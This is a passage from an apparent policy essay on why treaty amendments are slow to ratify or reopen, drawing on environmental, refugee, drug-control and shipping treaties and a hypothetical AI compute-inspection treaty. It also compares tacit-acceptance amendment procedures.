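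Opposition played a larger part in delaying the Basel Ban Amendment, which prohibits developed countries from exporting hazardous waste to developing ones. Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (2019) lists Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea, India, Brazil and Russia among the states that had not ratified it when it gained enough ratifications to enter into force. It is unlikely that so many large economies overlooked the amendment for 24 years. Other parties wanted to ratify but had trouble doing so, and the convention's secretariat helped some of them, according to the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts* (2019).

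The parties also disagreed about how many ratifications the Basel ban needed. According to *Ban Amendment*, an account by the campaign group Basel Action Network, they eventually settled on three-fourths of the countries that were parties in 1995. By 2019 the convention had 187 parties, and 97 had ratified the ban. Under the United Nations' usual method, which counts current parties, the ban would have needed 141 ratifications.

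The Convention 108 protocol had 34 ratifications in July 2026, 31 from before the end of 2023 and only three since. If the remaining 24 parties had kept up the early pace, about eight more would have ratified by July 2026, enough to bring the protocol into force. The Council of Europe's monthly *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) shows no new ratifications in September, October or November. The protocol was therefore almost certainly still short of the 38 ratifications it needed in late 2026.

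The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the main treaty on the ozone layer, went much faster. It commits parties to reducing their use of hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. It needed only twenty ratifications, got them in thirteen months, and took effect on 1 January 2019, the earliest date its text allowed. The protocol's four earlier amendments, which also needed twenty each, took between nineteen and twenty-seven months.

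Kigali's low threshold of twenty ratifications explains most of why it took effect sooner than Doha. Governments were slow to ratify it at first, at a pace that fits an average wait of about ten years per government, longer than Doha's. Ratification then sped up, and about a hundred parties had ratified by the middle of 2020, but under a three-fourths rule the amendment would still not have been in force. The disadvantage of a low threshold is that an amendment with twenty ratifications binds only twenty parties at first.

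### What makes a state slower to ratify

Explaining what delays ratification in general takes more evidence than six well-known amendments. Spilker and Koubi studied 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. They recorded whether each of about 160 countries ratified each treaty in each year it was open. Fewer than 1 per cent of the 538,036 resulting observations were ratifications. At that rate, a country would take more than a century on average to ratify a treaty, but the rate is low mainly because many countries never join treaties that matter little to them.

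The study compares the odds that a country ratifies in a given year, controlling for its wealth, trade, political system and other characteristics. Requiring legislative approval by simple majority had no significant effect. Requiring a supermajority lowered the odds by about a third. Spilker and Koubi found that the United States, where treaties need two-thirds of the Senate, did not account for this result on its own. The difference makes sense if governments usually control a simple majority in parliament but need opposition votes for a supermajority.

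The content of the treaty also mattered. Spilker and Koubi call a treaty "hard" if it has at least two of quantitative targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. Hard treaties had almost 24 per cent lower odds of ratification in any year. A treaty that sets a computing threshold and requires inspections to check compliance would be hard. Because ratification in any year is so rare, a 24 per cent fall in the odds would lengthen an average wait of four years to a little over five, and a supermajority requirement would lengthen it to about six.

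Financial or technical assistance for developing countries raised the odds of ratification by about 70 per cent. Treaties on global public goods, such as the climate, had lower odds of ratification than treaties on domestic ones, such as a country's own wildlife. A state can benefit from what others do for a global public good without ratifying the treaty itself. Governments would face a similar temptation with a limit on dangerous AI models.

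Two of the study's findings conflict with the waiting-time model. First, the model assumes that a remaining country's odds of ratifying stay constant, but in a treaty's early years they fell by roughly a quarter each year. This would be expected if keen governments ratify early and leave the indifferent and hostile ones behind, as seems to have happened with the Convention 108 protocol. Second, countries followed each other. Raising the number of earlier ratifications from its average to its maximum increased the chance of another in the same year by about ten percentage points, one of the largest effects in the study. A slow start can therefore slow later ratifications too, unless something like the Doha deadline intervenes.

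These results are correlations, and they describe new treaties rather than amendments. A state that already belongs to a treaty may find an amendment easier to accept than a new treaty, or easier to ignore. The study also applied 2007 constitutional rules to the whole half-century, although the results held when it left out the countries most likely to have changed their rules.

### Treaties at two speeds

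An amendment can enter into force for only some of a treaty's parties, leaving the rest under the older rules. The Basel ban, for example, binds only the parties that have consented to it. A developed country outside the ban may still export hazardous waste under the older rules to a developing country that accepts the shipment. Developing countries can refuse such imports, and many had banned them before the amendment took effect. Many developed countries had also already banned exports. The 24-year wait therefore overstates how long the ban took to have any practical effect.

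The Convention 108 protocol sets out two ways it can take effect. It can take effect for every party once all of them have ratified it. Failing that, from October 2023 it needs only 38 ratifications, but it then binds only the states that have ratified. In the meantime, parties may apply it provisionally, but only in their dealings with others that have chosen to do the same. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Norway have done so.

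Some treaties require each party's own acceptance only for amendments that add obligations. Under the convention of the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), an amendment without new obligations binds all parties once three-fourths have accepted it, including those that have not ratified it. An amendment with new obligations binds only the parties that accept it.

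This rule would help the sixty-state inspection treaty. Raising the threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ means fewer inspections for everyone, so forty-five ratifications could put the change into effect for all sixty parties at once. But under the tuna convention, an amendment counts as creating new obligations if even one party considers that it does. A government that wanted to keep the old threshold in its dealings with the others could make that claim, however weak its reasons.

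Partial ratification matters more when a few states do most of what a treaty regulates. The United States and China train most of the largest AI models. If sixty parties agreed to lower the inspection threshold and all but those two ratified the amendment, it would still miss most of the training it was meant to cover.

Parties can guard against this by requiring ratification from the states that matter most, but those states then gain something close to a veto. In 1986 the ILO adopted another amendment, which would abolish the permanent seats that the ten major industrial states hold on its governing body. By August 2025 it had 128 ratifications, three more than two-thirds of the membership, according to the ILO's *Instrument for the Amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (2025). It was still not in force, because it also needed ratification by five of the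 ten states whose seats it would remove.

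## Why governments leave a known mistake alone: the cost of reopening a treaty

Some corrections never reach the ratification stage because no government proposes them, even when every party prefers the corrected rule and the existing one is therefore outside the unanimity core. A government that asks the others to correct one article also gives them a chance to ask for changes to the rest.

### Package deals and unravelling

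In most large treaties, each party accepts some articles it dislikes to get others it wants. In the sixty-state inspection treaty, for example, countries with no large AI companies might have accepted inspectors in return for access to advanced chips, while countries with large ones insisted on an exemption for military models. Suppose all sixty now agree that the threshold should rise from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. The chip buyers may still ask for more chips in return for their consent, and a government that always disliked the military exemption has a chance to attack it. Countries may make such demands in good faith, because some will have gained bargaining power since they signed and would get better terms today.

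Talks on amending one article are hard to confine to that article, because amendment clauses rarely stop other parties from adding their own proposals. The ozone convention's clause, for example, lets any party propose amendments.

If the talks fail, the old text stays in force, but governments that have spent two years explaining what is wrong with it will find it harder to defend. A rejected proposal can also narrow how the treaty is interpreted. If the parties vote down a proposal to count the computing used to adapt finished models, a company can argue that the treaty never covered that computing. Some parties may leave, as several European governments did during the attempt to modernise the Energy Charter Treaty. At worst, the parties stop complying, withdraw, or replace the treaty with a weaker one.

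### When reopening is worthwhile

On these assumptions, the parties should reopen a treaty only if

yearly gain × years the gain lasts > fixed cost + (chance of unravelling × value of the bargain)

The fixed cost of reopening a treaty covers delegations, meetings and ministers' attention, and it is much the same for a small correction as for a large one. Suppose a correction would bring the parties a gain of 2 a year for 5 years, or 10 in total. Negotiating it would cost 3, and the whole treaty is worth 100 to them. If reopening the treaty has a 5 per cent chance of making it collapse, the expected cost is 3 + 5 = 8, so they should reopen it. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected cost is 3 + 10 = 13, so they should leave the mistake alone. The parties break even at a 7 per cent risk, but no foreign ministry can estimate the risk closely enough to tell 5 per cent from 10.

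The next table gives the yearly gain that a correction must exceed, with the same fixed cost and the same value for the bargain.

| Chance of unravelling | Gain lasts 2 years | Gain lasts 5 years | Gain lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 per cent | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 per cent | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 20 per cent | 11.5 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

AI rules may often belong in the two-year column. If a corrected computing threshold will be out of date again in two years, the correction must bring a gain of more than 4 a year to justify even a 5 per cent risk. Rapid technical change makes errors larger, but it also shortens how long each correction is useful.

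Errors too small to justify reopening accumulate. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent, a new error costing 0.5 a year appears at the start of each year, and one negotiation can fix them all. Fixing the first error would gain 2.5 over five years, against an expected cost of 13. The parties do better to wait until the sixth error, when a revision would gain 3 a year, or 15 in all. By then they have lost 7.5 to mistakes that nobody disputed. If governments reason this way, they will revise treaties rarely and change a great deal at once. (The example keeps the risk at 10 per cent throughout. A conference with six items on its agenda offers more to fight over than a conference with one, though also more to trade.)

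The rule also treats the parties as a single decision-maker, but in practice each government weighs its own gains and costs. The government that proposes a correction bears much of the fixed cost, and the blame if the talks go badly, but might receive only a sixtieth of the gain. So a correction that is worthwhile for the parties as a group may still have no sponsor.

Legislators face the same problem with a large statute, because a bill to fix one section gives the statute's opponents a chance to amend the others. The funding authorisation in the US Endangered Species Act expired in 1992. For more than thirty years afterwards, Congress funded the programme through annual spending bills rather than reauthorise the Act, partly because its supporters feared that opponents would use a reauthorisation bill to weaken it. EU governments have been similarly wary of reopening the Union's founding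 treaties.

But legislators can contain the risk better than diplomats can. The House of Representatives normally bars amendments on unrelated subjects, and its majority can forbid all amendments to a bill. Companies cannot withdraw from a statute. A hostile majority can rewrite a statute even if the statute's supporters never reopen it, so proposing a correction adds less risk. An agency runs hardly any such risk when it changes one number in its own rule. If the procedure cost the agency 1, it would fix the first of the small errors immediately.

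### The repair of the deep seabed rules

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea was a package deal that more than 150 states negotiated between 1973 and 1982. Coastal states gained rights over resources out to 200 nautical miles, and naval powers gained passage through straits. Developing countries gained Part XI, which put mining of the deep seabed under an international authority. The convention allows almost no reservations, so a state could not accept the rules on straits and reject those on seabed mining.

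Industrial countries objected to several provisions of Part XI, which limited how much metal companies could mine, obliged them to make their technology available to the authority's own mining enterprise, and allowed a later conference to change the mining system by a three-fourths majority, even for states that disagreed. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the convention. By November 1993 it nonetheless had sixty ratifications, mostly from developing countries, and was due to enter into force a year later.

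The UN Secretary-General had begun informal consultations on Part XI in 1990. They led to a separate agreement, which the General Assembly adopted in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The agreement left the words of Part XI in place but listed provisions that "shall not apply", including the production limits and the duty to share technology. Where the two texts conflict, the agreement prevails. Any state that ratified the convention after that also accepted the agreement, and states applied the agreement provisionally from the day the convention entered into force.

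Reopening was unusually attractive here. Without the repair, most of the countries whose companies could mine the seabed would have stayed outside the convention. A separate text on Part XI kept the straits and the 200-mile zones out of the talks. Low metal prices had made commercial mining a distant prospect, so nobody was giving up current income. Governments also had good reason to act before the convention entered into force, because amending Part XI afterwards would have required consensus in the seabed authority's council and then ratification by three-fourths of the parties.

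Even so, the 1994 agreement that repaired the convention came twelve years after the United States refused to sign the original text. The United States signed the agreement but has never ratified the convention, and more than a dozen states that ratified the convention early have not formally accepted the agreement.

The seabed case suggests that the decision rule should count only the extra risk of reopening a treaty, compared with leaving the text alone. A mining regime without the mining countries was likely to fail anyway, so reopening it put little at stake. The two sides of the argument over the Refugee Convention disagree about how much risk reopening would add.

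### The Refugee Convention

The 1951 Refugee Convention defines who is a refugee and forbids parties to return refugees to places where they would be in danger, a principle called non-refoulement. At first it covered only people displaced by events before 1951. A protocol removed that limit in 1967, and *The Turbulent Destiny of the Refugee Convention* (Chetail, 2026) reports that the text has not changed since. The Convention and the protocol now have 149 parties between them.

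Mainstream politicians in Europe and the United States began openly calling for reform in 2025, according to the Irish Times' *A taboo has broken* (2025). The most prominent advocate was the Trump administration, which presented five principles for asylum at an event in New York that September. They would require people to claim asylum in the first country they enter and would make protection temporary, according to Ghezelbash, in *The Refugee Convention is under threat, but it is not the problem*. The administration's main argument is that economic migrants use asylum to get round immigration law, as it told the governing committee of the UN refugee agency, UNHCR (*U.S. Statement at the 76th Session of the UNHCR Executive Committee*, 2025). A year later it called for reform again at the Security Council, according to Alwihda Info's *L'ONU et les États-Unis appellent à réformer le système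 d'asile* (2026).

Few governments have publicly gone as far. Officials from Bangladesh, Kosovo, Liberia and Panama joined the New York event and said they were open to change, but did not explicitly endorse the American principles, according to The Jerusalem Post. Austria and several other states asked governments to implement the convention in a way that prevents abuse, which would not require a new text, European Newsroom reported. On the convention's 75th anniversary, the European Union called it "the essential legal framework" while tightening its own asylum rules, according to AMES News.

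The United States also lacks the simplest legal means of reopening the convention. Article 45 lets any party request a revision at any time, but the United States is a party only to the 1967 protocol, as Amnesty International's *The Trump administration’s call to ‘reframe’ the global asylum system* (2025) points out.

Some supporters of the convention want to change it too. The Migration Policy Institute's *Mending, Not Ending, the Refugee Convention Could Save the Protection System* proposes a second protocol, limited to filling a few gaps. It would set rules for refugees who move on from a first safe country, provide for sudden mass displacement, and share costs with the countries that host most refugees. The institute argues that a protocol would avoid a debate on the core text and could be quick, since governments adopted the 1967 protocol 21 months after the process began. It also warns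 that governments that cannot adjust the convention may ignore it or leave.

The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies, an advocacy group, replied that negotiations on even a narrow protocol would open all of refugee law to renegotiation. Its *We Must Reaffirm not “Reform” the Refugee Convention* (2025) objects that the institute never explains how negotiators would keep to three topics while the United States was considering revising the treaty or withdrawing from it. The paper also reads the precedent differently, noting that the 1967 protocol fundamentally changed the convention by extending it to refugees everywhere. But in 1967 governments were widening protection, under pressure from newly independent African states, whereas the American principles would narrow it. The precedent is therefore better evidence that a protocol can be agreed quickly than that one would be safe now.

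Filippo Grandi, then head of UNHCR, warned that reopening the 1951 Refugee Convention in such a politicised climate would be "a catastrophic error". He argued that the difficulties lie in applying the convention, since states may already return people who do not need protection (Grandi (2025), in *High Commissioner's Opening Statement to the 76th plenary session*). He added that any reform must reflect the situation of low- and middle-income countries, which host three-quarters of the world's refugees. In July 2026, his successor marked the convention's 75th anniversary by calling on governments to renew its promise, and did not discuss revising it (Salih (2026), in *High Commissioner's speech marking the 75th anniversary of the 1951 Refugee Convention*).

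A government content with the present rules could keep them by not ratifying a new protocol. Refugees have the most to lose, but they have no vote. This may be why UNHCR and advocacy groups warn about unravelling more loudly than most governments do.

### Whether the fear is an excuse

Anyone who likes a treaty's current text has a reason to exaggerate the danger of reopening it. Such claims are hard to disprove, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the treaty stays closed. Several kinds of evidence could help separate a real fear that the treaty would unravel from a preference for the existing text.

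One way to tell whether people object to a change or fear the negotiation is to see how they respond to a change that could not spread to other articles. The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies says it would oppose the Migration Policy Institute's three changes even if negotiators could confine them, because it thinks they would weaken protection, so it objects at least partly to the changes themselves. Grandi seems more to fear the negotiation, because under him UNHCR issued guidance on transferring asylum seekers to other countries and on centres for returning people who do not need protection.

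Even governments that dislike a treaty's text can be reluctant to reopen it, and attachment to the text cannot explain their reluctance. European governments unhappy with how courts apply the European Convention on Human Rights to migration settled for a political declaration, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. Their choice is consistent with a fear that reopening the treaty would unravel it, but also with governments having little need to amend a rule they can evade. Chetail argues that states evade the Refugee Convention by moving asylum processing abroad or pushing people back at the border, while keeping up an appearance of compliance.

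Neither the 1967 protocol nor the 1994 seabed agreement made its parent treaty unravel. This is limited evidence that reopening treaties is safe, because governments tend to reopen them when the risk seems low. A better test would compare treaties that require their parties to renegotiate on a fixed date with similar treaties that do not. If the compulsory renegotiations seldom did lasting damage, the fear of reopening treaties would look exaggerated.

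Refusing to discuss a treaty's flaws may also be risky. Völkerrechtsblog's *Hiding in Plain Sight* argues that states increasingly want to choose which refugees they admit, and may abandon the Refugee Convention if nobody will discuss how such selection fits with its strict ban on discrimination. Ghezelbash, who directs the Kaldor Centre for refugee law in Sydney, fears instead that concessions meant to head off radical proposals will dilute the convention's basic principles. He agrees that the danger has grown, and said in a speech reported in the Kaldor Centre's *At 75, the Refugee Convention is under attack, Ghezelbash warns* (2026) that open challenges to the convention had become a greater threat than quiet non-compliance.

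UNHCR's motives are harder to judge than the governments', because the agency has its own stake in the outcome. The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies warned that a new High Commissioner who steered an American-led reform might preside over the agency's demise.

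## Whether treaty secretariats resist change or promote it

The staff of many treaty bodies, including UNHCR, have a stake in the text of their treaty. Suppose the sixty-state inspection treaty employs 300 inspectors, who check 3,000 models a year with the threshold at 10²⁴. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would leave only 40 models to check, enough work for four inspectors. The staff whose jobs are at risk also prepare the treaty's meetings and write its technical reports.

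The general claim is that people who gain from an existing rule slow down its revision. They include permanent staff, experts whose reputations rest on the advice behind the rule, and companies that have paid to comply and would lose an advantage over rivals that have not. By the same reasoning, these people should welcome some changes. For example, a threshold of 10²³ would give the inspectors more models to check. If secretariats care most about jobs and budgets, they should resist loosening a rule and promote tightening it.

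A secretariat has no vote, so its staff must work through governments. The staff prepare the agenda and can leave discussion of the threshold until the last afternoon. They often write the first draft of a decision, and small delegations without their own specialists tend to accept it. Their lawyers can advise that the existing text does not permit a change without a full amendment. They may choose the members of an expert panel and the question it answers. The head of the secretariat can call a proposal a threat to the treaty's integrity, which makes the proposal more awkward to support.

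Staff who want a change can use the same methods. But under a unanimity rule, blocking a change is much easier than promoting one, because staff who oppose it need to win over only one government.

### Why staff might cling to a rule

Secretariat staff may resist change out of habit as well as to protect their jobs. Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, trace much of the dysfunction in these organizations to bureaucratic culture. Officials follow standard procedures, which make them competent at complicated tasks, but over time they may fit the mission to the procedures they know. At the World Bank, according to one observer, staff kept collecting the same data and derived their development goals from it. AI inspectors who have always counted training operations might likewise keep counting them after the number no longer indicates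 danger.

Barnett and Finnemore describe four other ways in which bureaucratic culture can defeat an organisation's purpose. Officials may apply a general formula where it does not fit, as critics said of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in the Asian financial crisis. Professional training and a lack of competitors can insulate them from feedback. Departments with different outlooks can produce contradictory policies. Small exceptions can become normal, as when UNHCR gradually lowered its barriers to returning refugees to their home countries. In that case, bureaucratic habit weakened a rule rather than preserving it, although nobody amended the text.

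Barnett and Finnemore offer these cases as illustrations, and hardly any concern a treaty amendment. They also acknowledge a rival explanation, that organisations often pursue bad policies because they are too weak to resist the states that control them.

Jinnah (2014) argues in *Post-Treaty Politics* that secretariats, besides collecting information and organising meetings, can influence how resources are allocated, how states cooperate and how much power states have over one another. It is therefore plausible that staff affect whether a treaty changes, but this does not show whether they resist change or promote it.

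### Organisations that outlive their purpose

If staff protect existing arrangements, organisations with more staff should last longer. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, followed a sample of 150 international organisations between 1815 and 2014. By the end, 89 still existed, 36 had ended outright, 16 had been replaced by successors, and nine had merged into existing organisations.

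In any given year, organisations with more than fifty staff had a 77 to 90 per cent lower risk of ceasing to exist than smaller ones, depending on the statistical model. Only four large organisations ceased to exist. Three of them, including the League of Nations, did so after upheavals such as the Second World War and the end of the Cold War. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, closed after its field changed rapidly and UNESCO began to compete with it. An amendment or expiry clause in the founding treaty made no significant difference to survival.

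Debre and Dijkstra leave open why staff size matters. Staff may fight for their organisation, or even for their pensions, as the political economist Susan Strange suggested. Or powerful states may give more staff to the organisations they value most and would keep alive anyway. The study also had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. It counted an organisation as small where written sources gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy, which may exaggerate the effect of size.

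Staff size had no significant effect on whether a successor replaced an organisation. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that staff may not mind a replacement, or may even gain from one, as long as they keep their jobs. Amending a treaty is more like replacing an organisation than closing one. Staff may therefore fight hard to keep the treaty in force but care much less about its terms.

An organisation can survive without achieving much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) classified international economic organisations since 1950 and found about 52 per cent functioning, 10 per cent dead and 38 per cent "zombies", which keep their offices open but make little progress towards their goals. Organisations were more likely to function if they could attract talented staff and let them make policy, so the zombies are weaker evidence than they first appear that staff keep obsolete arrangements going.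 Governments can also halt an organisation without any help from its staff. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting after Libya refused to take over its presidency in 1994, and an attempt to revive it in 2001 collapsed when Morocco's foreign minister stayed away.

### Cannabis and the Narcotics Control Board

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) is a clear example of a treaty body defending the text of a treaty. Governments elect its thirteen members, who monitor how states apply the United Nations drug conventions. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs limits the use of controlled drugs to medical and scientific purposes, and the INCB holds that this rules out legal recreational cannabis. The board repeated this objection in every annual report in the decade after Uruguay and the first American states legalised recreational cannabis, according to IDPC's *Willful blindness*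 (2023), a commentary from a network of drug policy groups. In its report for 2022, the board suggested that governments instead decriminalise cannabis offences, which it considers compatible with the conventions (UN Information Service (2023)).

The board's objections did not stop legalisation. By December 2025, Canada, Uruguay and 28 jurisdictions in the United States had legalised non-medical cannabis, according to the UN drugs office's *Cannabis legalization and regulations*.

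It is also doubtful that the INCB kept the convention's text from changing. Many governments oppose legalisation, and if even one party objects, an amendment cannot take effect without a conference. INCB (2026) acknowledges that members of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, where governments make UN drug policy, disagree about how the conventions apply to non-medical cannabis. In 2024 the commission put resolutions to a vote for the first time, and in 2025 members demanded votes on every draft resolution. With governments this divided, an amendment would probably have failed even if the board had not objected. Its objections mattered more for reinterpretation, because a government could hardly present legalisation as an accepted reading of the convention while the body that monitors the convention disagreed.

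### The review of coca leaf

Experts have a more direct say over which substances the 1961 convention controls. The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses a substance and recommends how strictly to control it, and the commission votes only if the WHO recommends a change. Bolivia once left the convention over coca and later rejoined. In June 2023 it asked for a review of coca leaf, which the convention lists in Schedule I alongside cocaine.

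Outside academics spent a year reviewing the scientific literature for the WHO and found no evidence that coca leaf causes meaningful harm to public health. The WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence nevertheless recommended in December 2025 that the leaf stay in Schedule I, because cocaine is easy and profitable to extract from it and the cocaine market is growing. The commission therefore held no vote on coca at its meeting in March 2026, according to WHO (2026).

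In *Coca review denouement*, Jelsma and Walsh, who wanted coca leaf removed from the treaty schedules, blame the WHO's procedure for its staying there. The secretariat chose the committee's fourteen members and left out anyone from the Andean region or with earlier expertise on coca, arguing that such people might have preconceived opinions. A WHO lawyer and observers from the INCB and the UN drugs office gave the committee legal advice. The committee then treated coca leaf as "convertible" into cocaine, a category that Jelsma and Walsh say had previously covered only chemical precursors. They add that other treaty articles would still control coca growing for cocaine if the leaf were removed from the schedules.

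The secretariat could reasonably want a panel without settled opinions, and one of the WHO's representatives told governments that no member of the committee dissented (CND Blog's *Interactive dialogue on the WHO ECDD recommendations* (2025)). The committee had already cited the ease of extracting cocaine when it kept coca in Schedule I in 1992, so the main argument did not originate with the officials who advised it in 2025.

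Governments were pushing in the same direction. The United States, France and Peru spoke against removing coca during the review. *The World Health Organization coca review* (Jelsma, 2026) recounts that thirty years earlier, a WHO research project had produced evidence for changing the rule, concluding that traditional coca use appeared to do no harm, but the United States prevented publication by threatening to cut the organisation's funding.

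The same committee meeting that considered coca also recommended controls on three synthetic drugs, and the commission imposed them within five months. There were good reasons to act quickly, since two of the drugs were potent opioids linked to overdose deaths and none had a recognised medical use. The contrast with the failure to loosen controls on coca therefore does not necessarily show that officials wanted to preserve their work. In 2019 the WHO recommended loosening controls on cannabis by taking it out of the convention's most restrictive schedule, and the commission agreed in December 2020 by 27 votes to 25.

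### The ozone panels

In the ozone regime, experts helped to speed up revision. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its parties to reassess their controls at least every four years from 1990, so no government has to persuade the others that the rules need review. The parties must also convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment.

The original Montreal Protocol would have halved richer countries' consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1989 the first assessment panels reported that much deeper cuts were needed. The parties agreed in 1990 that these countries would stop using CFCs almost entirely by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline to 1996. An adjustment procedure let them change such dates without ratification. The technology panel included engineers from companies that used the chemicals, who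 could tell governments which substitutes worked in practice. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, called informal meetings of key delegations and proposed his own compromise texts.

The panels and Tolba worked in favourable conditions. Scientists had linked CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole, large producers had substitutes to sell, and several leading governments already wanted faster cuts. The revisions also made the rules stricter, so they do not show that a secretariat would help loosen a rule that kept its staff employed.

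Staff at other international organizations have also promoted change. Debre and Dijkstra cite research finding that European Union officials helped governments conclude several rounds of treaty negotiations, and that IMF staff were central to giving the fund a new role after the 2008 financial crisis.

Regular assessments by outside experts would help the inspection treaty most at the recognition stage, because inspectors who knew that most of their work was pointless would find it harder to keep that to themselves.

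### How national regulators compare

National agencies also have staff and budgets to protect, and the companies they regulate may have invested heavily in complying. Barnett and Finnemore expect any bureaucracy to show some tendency to put procedures before purpose. In a 1976 study that Debre and Dijkstra quote, Herbert Kaufman called American government agencies "active, energetic, persistent participants" in the politics of their own survival.

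A national agency may have more power over a rule than a treaty secretariat does, because it can write the rule itself. In 1972 campaigners petitioned the US government to move cannabis out of the most restrictive schedule in federal drug law, a decision on which no foreign government had a vote. The responsible agency first refused to accept the petition, arguing that the 1961 convention left it no choice. An administrative judge at its successor, the Drug Enforcement Administration, recommended the move in 1988. The head of that agency rejected the recommendation the next year, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1994, 22 years after the campaigners filed the petition.

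Domestic officials are easier to overrule than a treaty secretariat, however. Congress can replace an agency's rule without the agency's consent, and the President can dismiss the heads of most agencies. The parties to a treaty can also overrule their secretariat, but only by acting together, often under a voting rule that protects the existing text. A treaty's amendment procedure therefore gives officials who want to keep a rule more help than national law does. Secretariats probably also get weaker feedback, since they answer to no voters and few courts review their work.

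Staff resistance probably explains only a small part of why treaties are harder to revise than national law. If the parties to the inspection treaty meet every two years, a secretariat that keeps the threshold off one agenda delays a correction by two years. Ratification alone delayed the Doha, TRIPS, ILO and Basel amendments by eight to 24 years.

The evidence for even this modest estimate is thin. In the cannabis and coca cases, powerful governments wanted the same result as the officials, so it is hard to tell whether the officials made any difference. The survival studies measure how long organisations last, whereas a direct test would compare how quickly similar errors are corrected in treaties with large and small secretariats.

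## Amendment procedures that avoid the veto, and why states often refuse them

Some treaties let their parties make changes without unanimous agreement and without waiting for parliaments to approve them. The governments that wrote these treaties gave up the veto in advance, but usually only for technical annexes. The best-known device is tacit acceptance, under which an adopted amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object.

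Under tacit acceptance, a government that does nothing is treated as accepting an amendment. Suppose twenty parties to the sixty-state inspection treaty want to raise the threshold, thirty-five are indifferent and five are opposed. If the amendment needs forty-five ratifications, twenty-five indifferent governments must take it through their national procedures, which can last years. If instead it takes effect unless a third of the parties object, twenty governments would have to write to the depositary to stop it. Only five want to, so the amendment takes effect on time and binds the other fifty-five. Tacit acceptance would therefore have helped most with the Doha and ILO amendments, which governments neglected, and less with the Basel ban, which several large economies opposed.

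### Shipping, ozone, chemical weapons and health

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, turned to tacit acceptance after its older amendment method failed. Under the older method, two-thirds of the parties had to accept any amendment to the 1960 convention on safety at sea. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none ever took effect.

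The convention that replaced it in 1974, known as SOLAS, has a different procedure for most of its technical annex. The IMO circulates a proposal at least six months before its safety committee considers it. The committee can adopt the amendment by two-thirds of the parties present and voting, if at least a third of all parties are present. It then sets a period for objections, normally two years but sometimes as little as one. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the period ends, for every party that has not objected.

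The parties have since amended SOLAS at least 58 times, and its associated codes more often. Governments rarely gain much by objecting to an amendment, because their ships can still get into trouble for ignoring it in the ports of countries that apply it. The tonnage test gives some small states unusual weight. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register over two-fifths of the world's tonnage, so they need few allies to block an amendment.

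The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is stricter, because it has no opt-out. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can change the timetable for phasing out a chemical, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new timetable binds every party six months after the depositary circulates it, and a government can avoid it only by leaving the protocol. Parties adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, each time by consensus. But an adjustment can only alter controls on chemicals the protocol already covers, so adding a new group, as the Kigali Amendment did, requires ratification.

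Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly distinguishes ordinary amendments from technical or administrative changes to most of the annexes. A single negative vote at an amendment conference defeats an ordinary amendment. A technical or administrative change goes to the Executive Council, a body of 41 parties, which has ninety days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no party objects within another ninety days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the decision moves to the full conference, where two-thirds of those voting can approve the change if there is no consensus. An approved change binds all parties 180 days after the organisation's head notifies them.

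The parties first used this procedure to change the convention's lists of chemicals after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of nerve agents to the strictest list. Russia at first opposed the plan and proposed its own additions. The conference adopted both sets by consensus in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020, twenty months after the first proposal.

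The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to outbreaks, allow each state to opt out. The World Health Assembly can adopt an amendment by majority vote, though it normally seeks consensus. A state then has ten months from the official notification to reject the amendment or enter a reservation, and the amendment takes effect for the rest after twelve. (The periods used to be eighteen and twenty-four months. The assembly shortened them in 2022, and a few states rejected even that.)

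In June 2024 the assembly adopted a larger set of amendments by consensus, including a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency". The WHO notified governments on 19 September 2024. The United States, which had already given notice that it would leave the organisation, rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty. They took effect for most other states that September, although under a unanimity rule the American rejection would have blocked them for everyone.

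| Procedure | Who can adopt a change | Shortest time to take effect | Who can stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS annex | Two-thirds of parties voting | 18 months | Any party that objects in time |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities in both groups of countries | 6 months from circulation | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention annexes | Council and no objection, or the conference by two-thirds | 180 days from notification of approval | Nobody |
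| International Health Regulations | Majority of the World Health Assembly | 12 months from notification | Any state that rejects in time |
| 1968 Convention on Road Traffic | No vote; fails if a third of parties reject it or ask for a conference | 18 months from circulation | Any party that rejects it or asks for a conference |

### The rule that every vehicle has a driver

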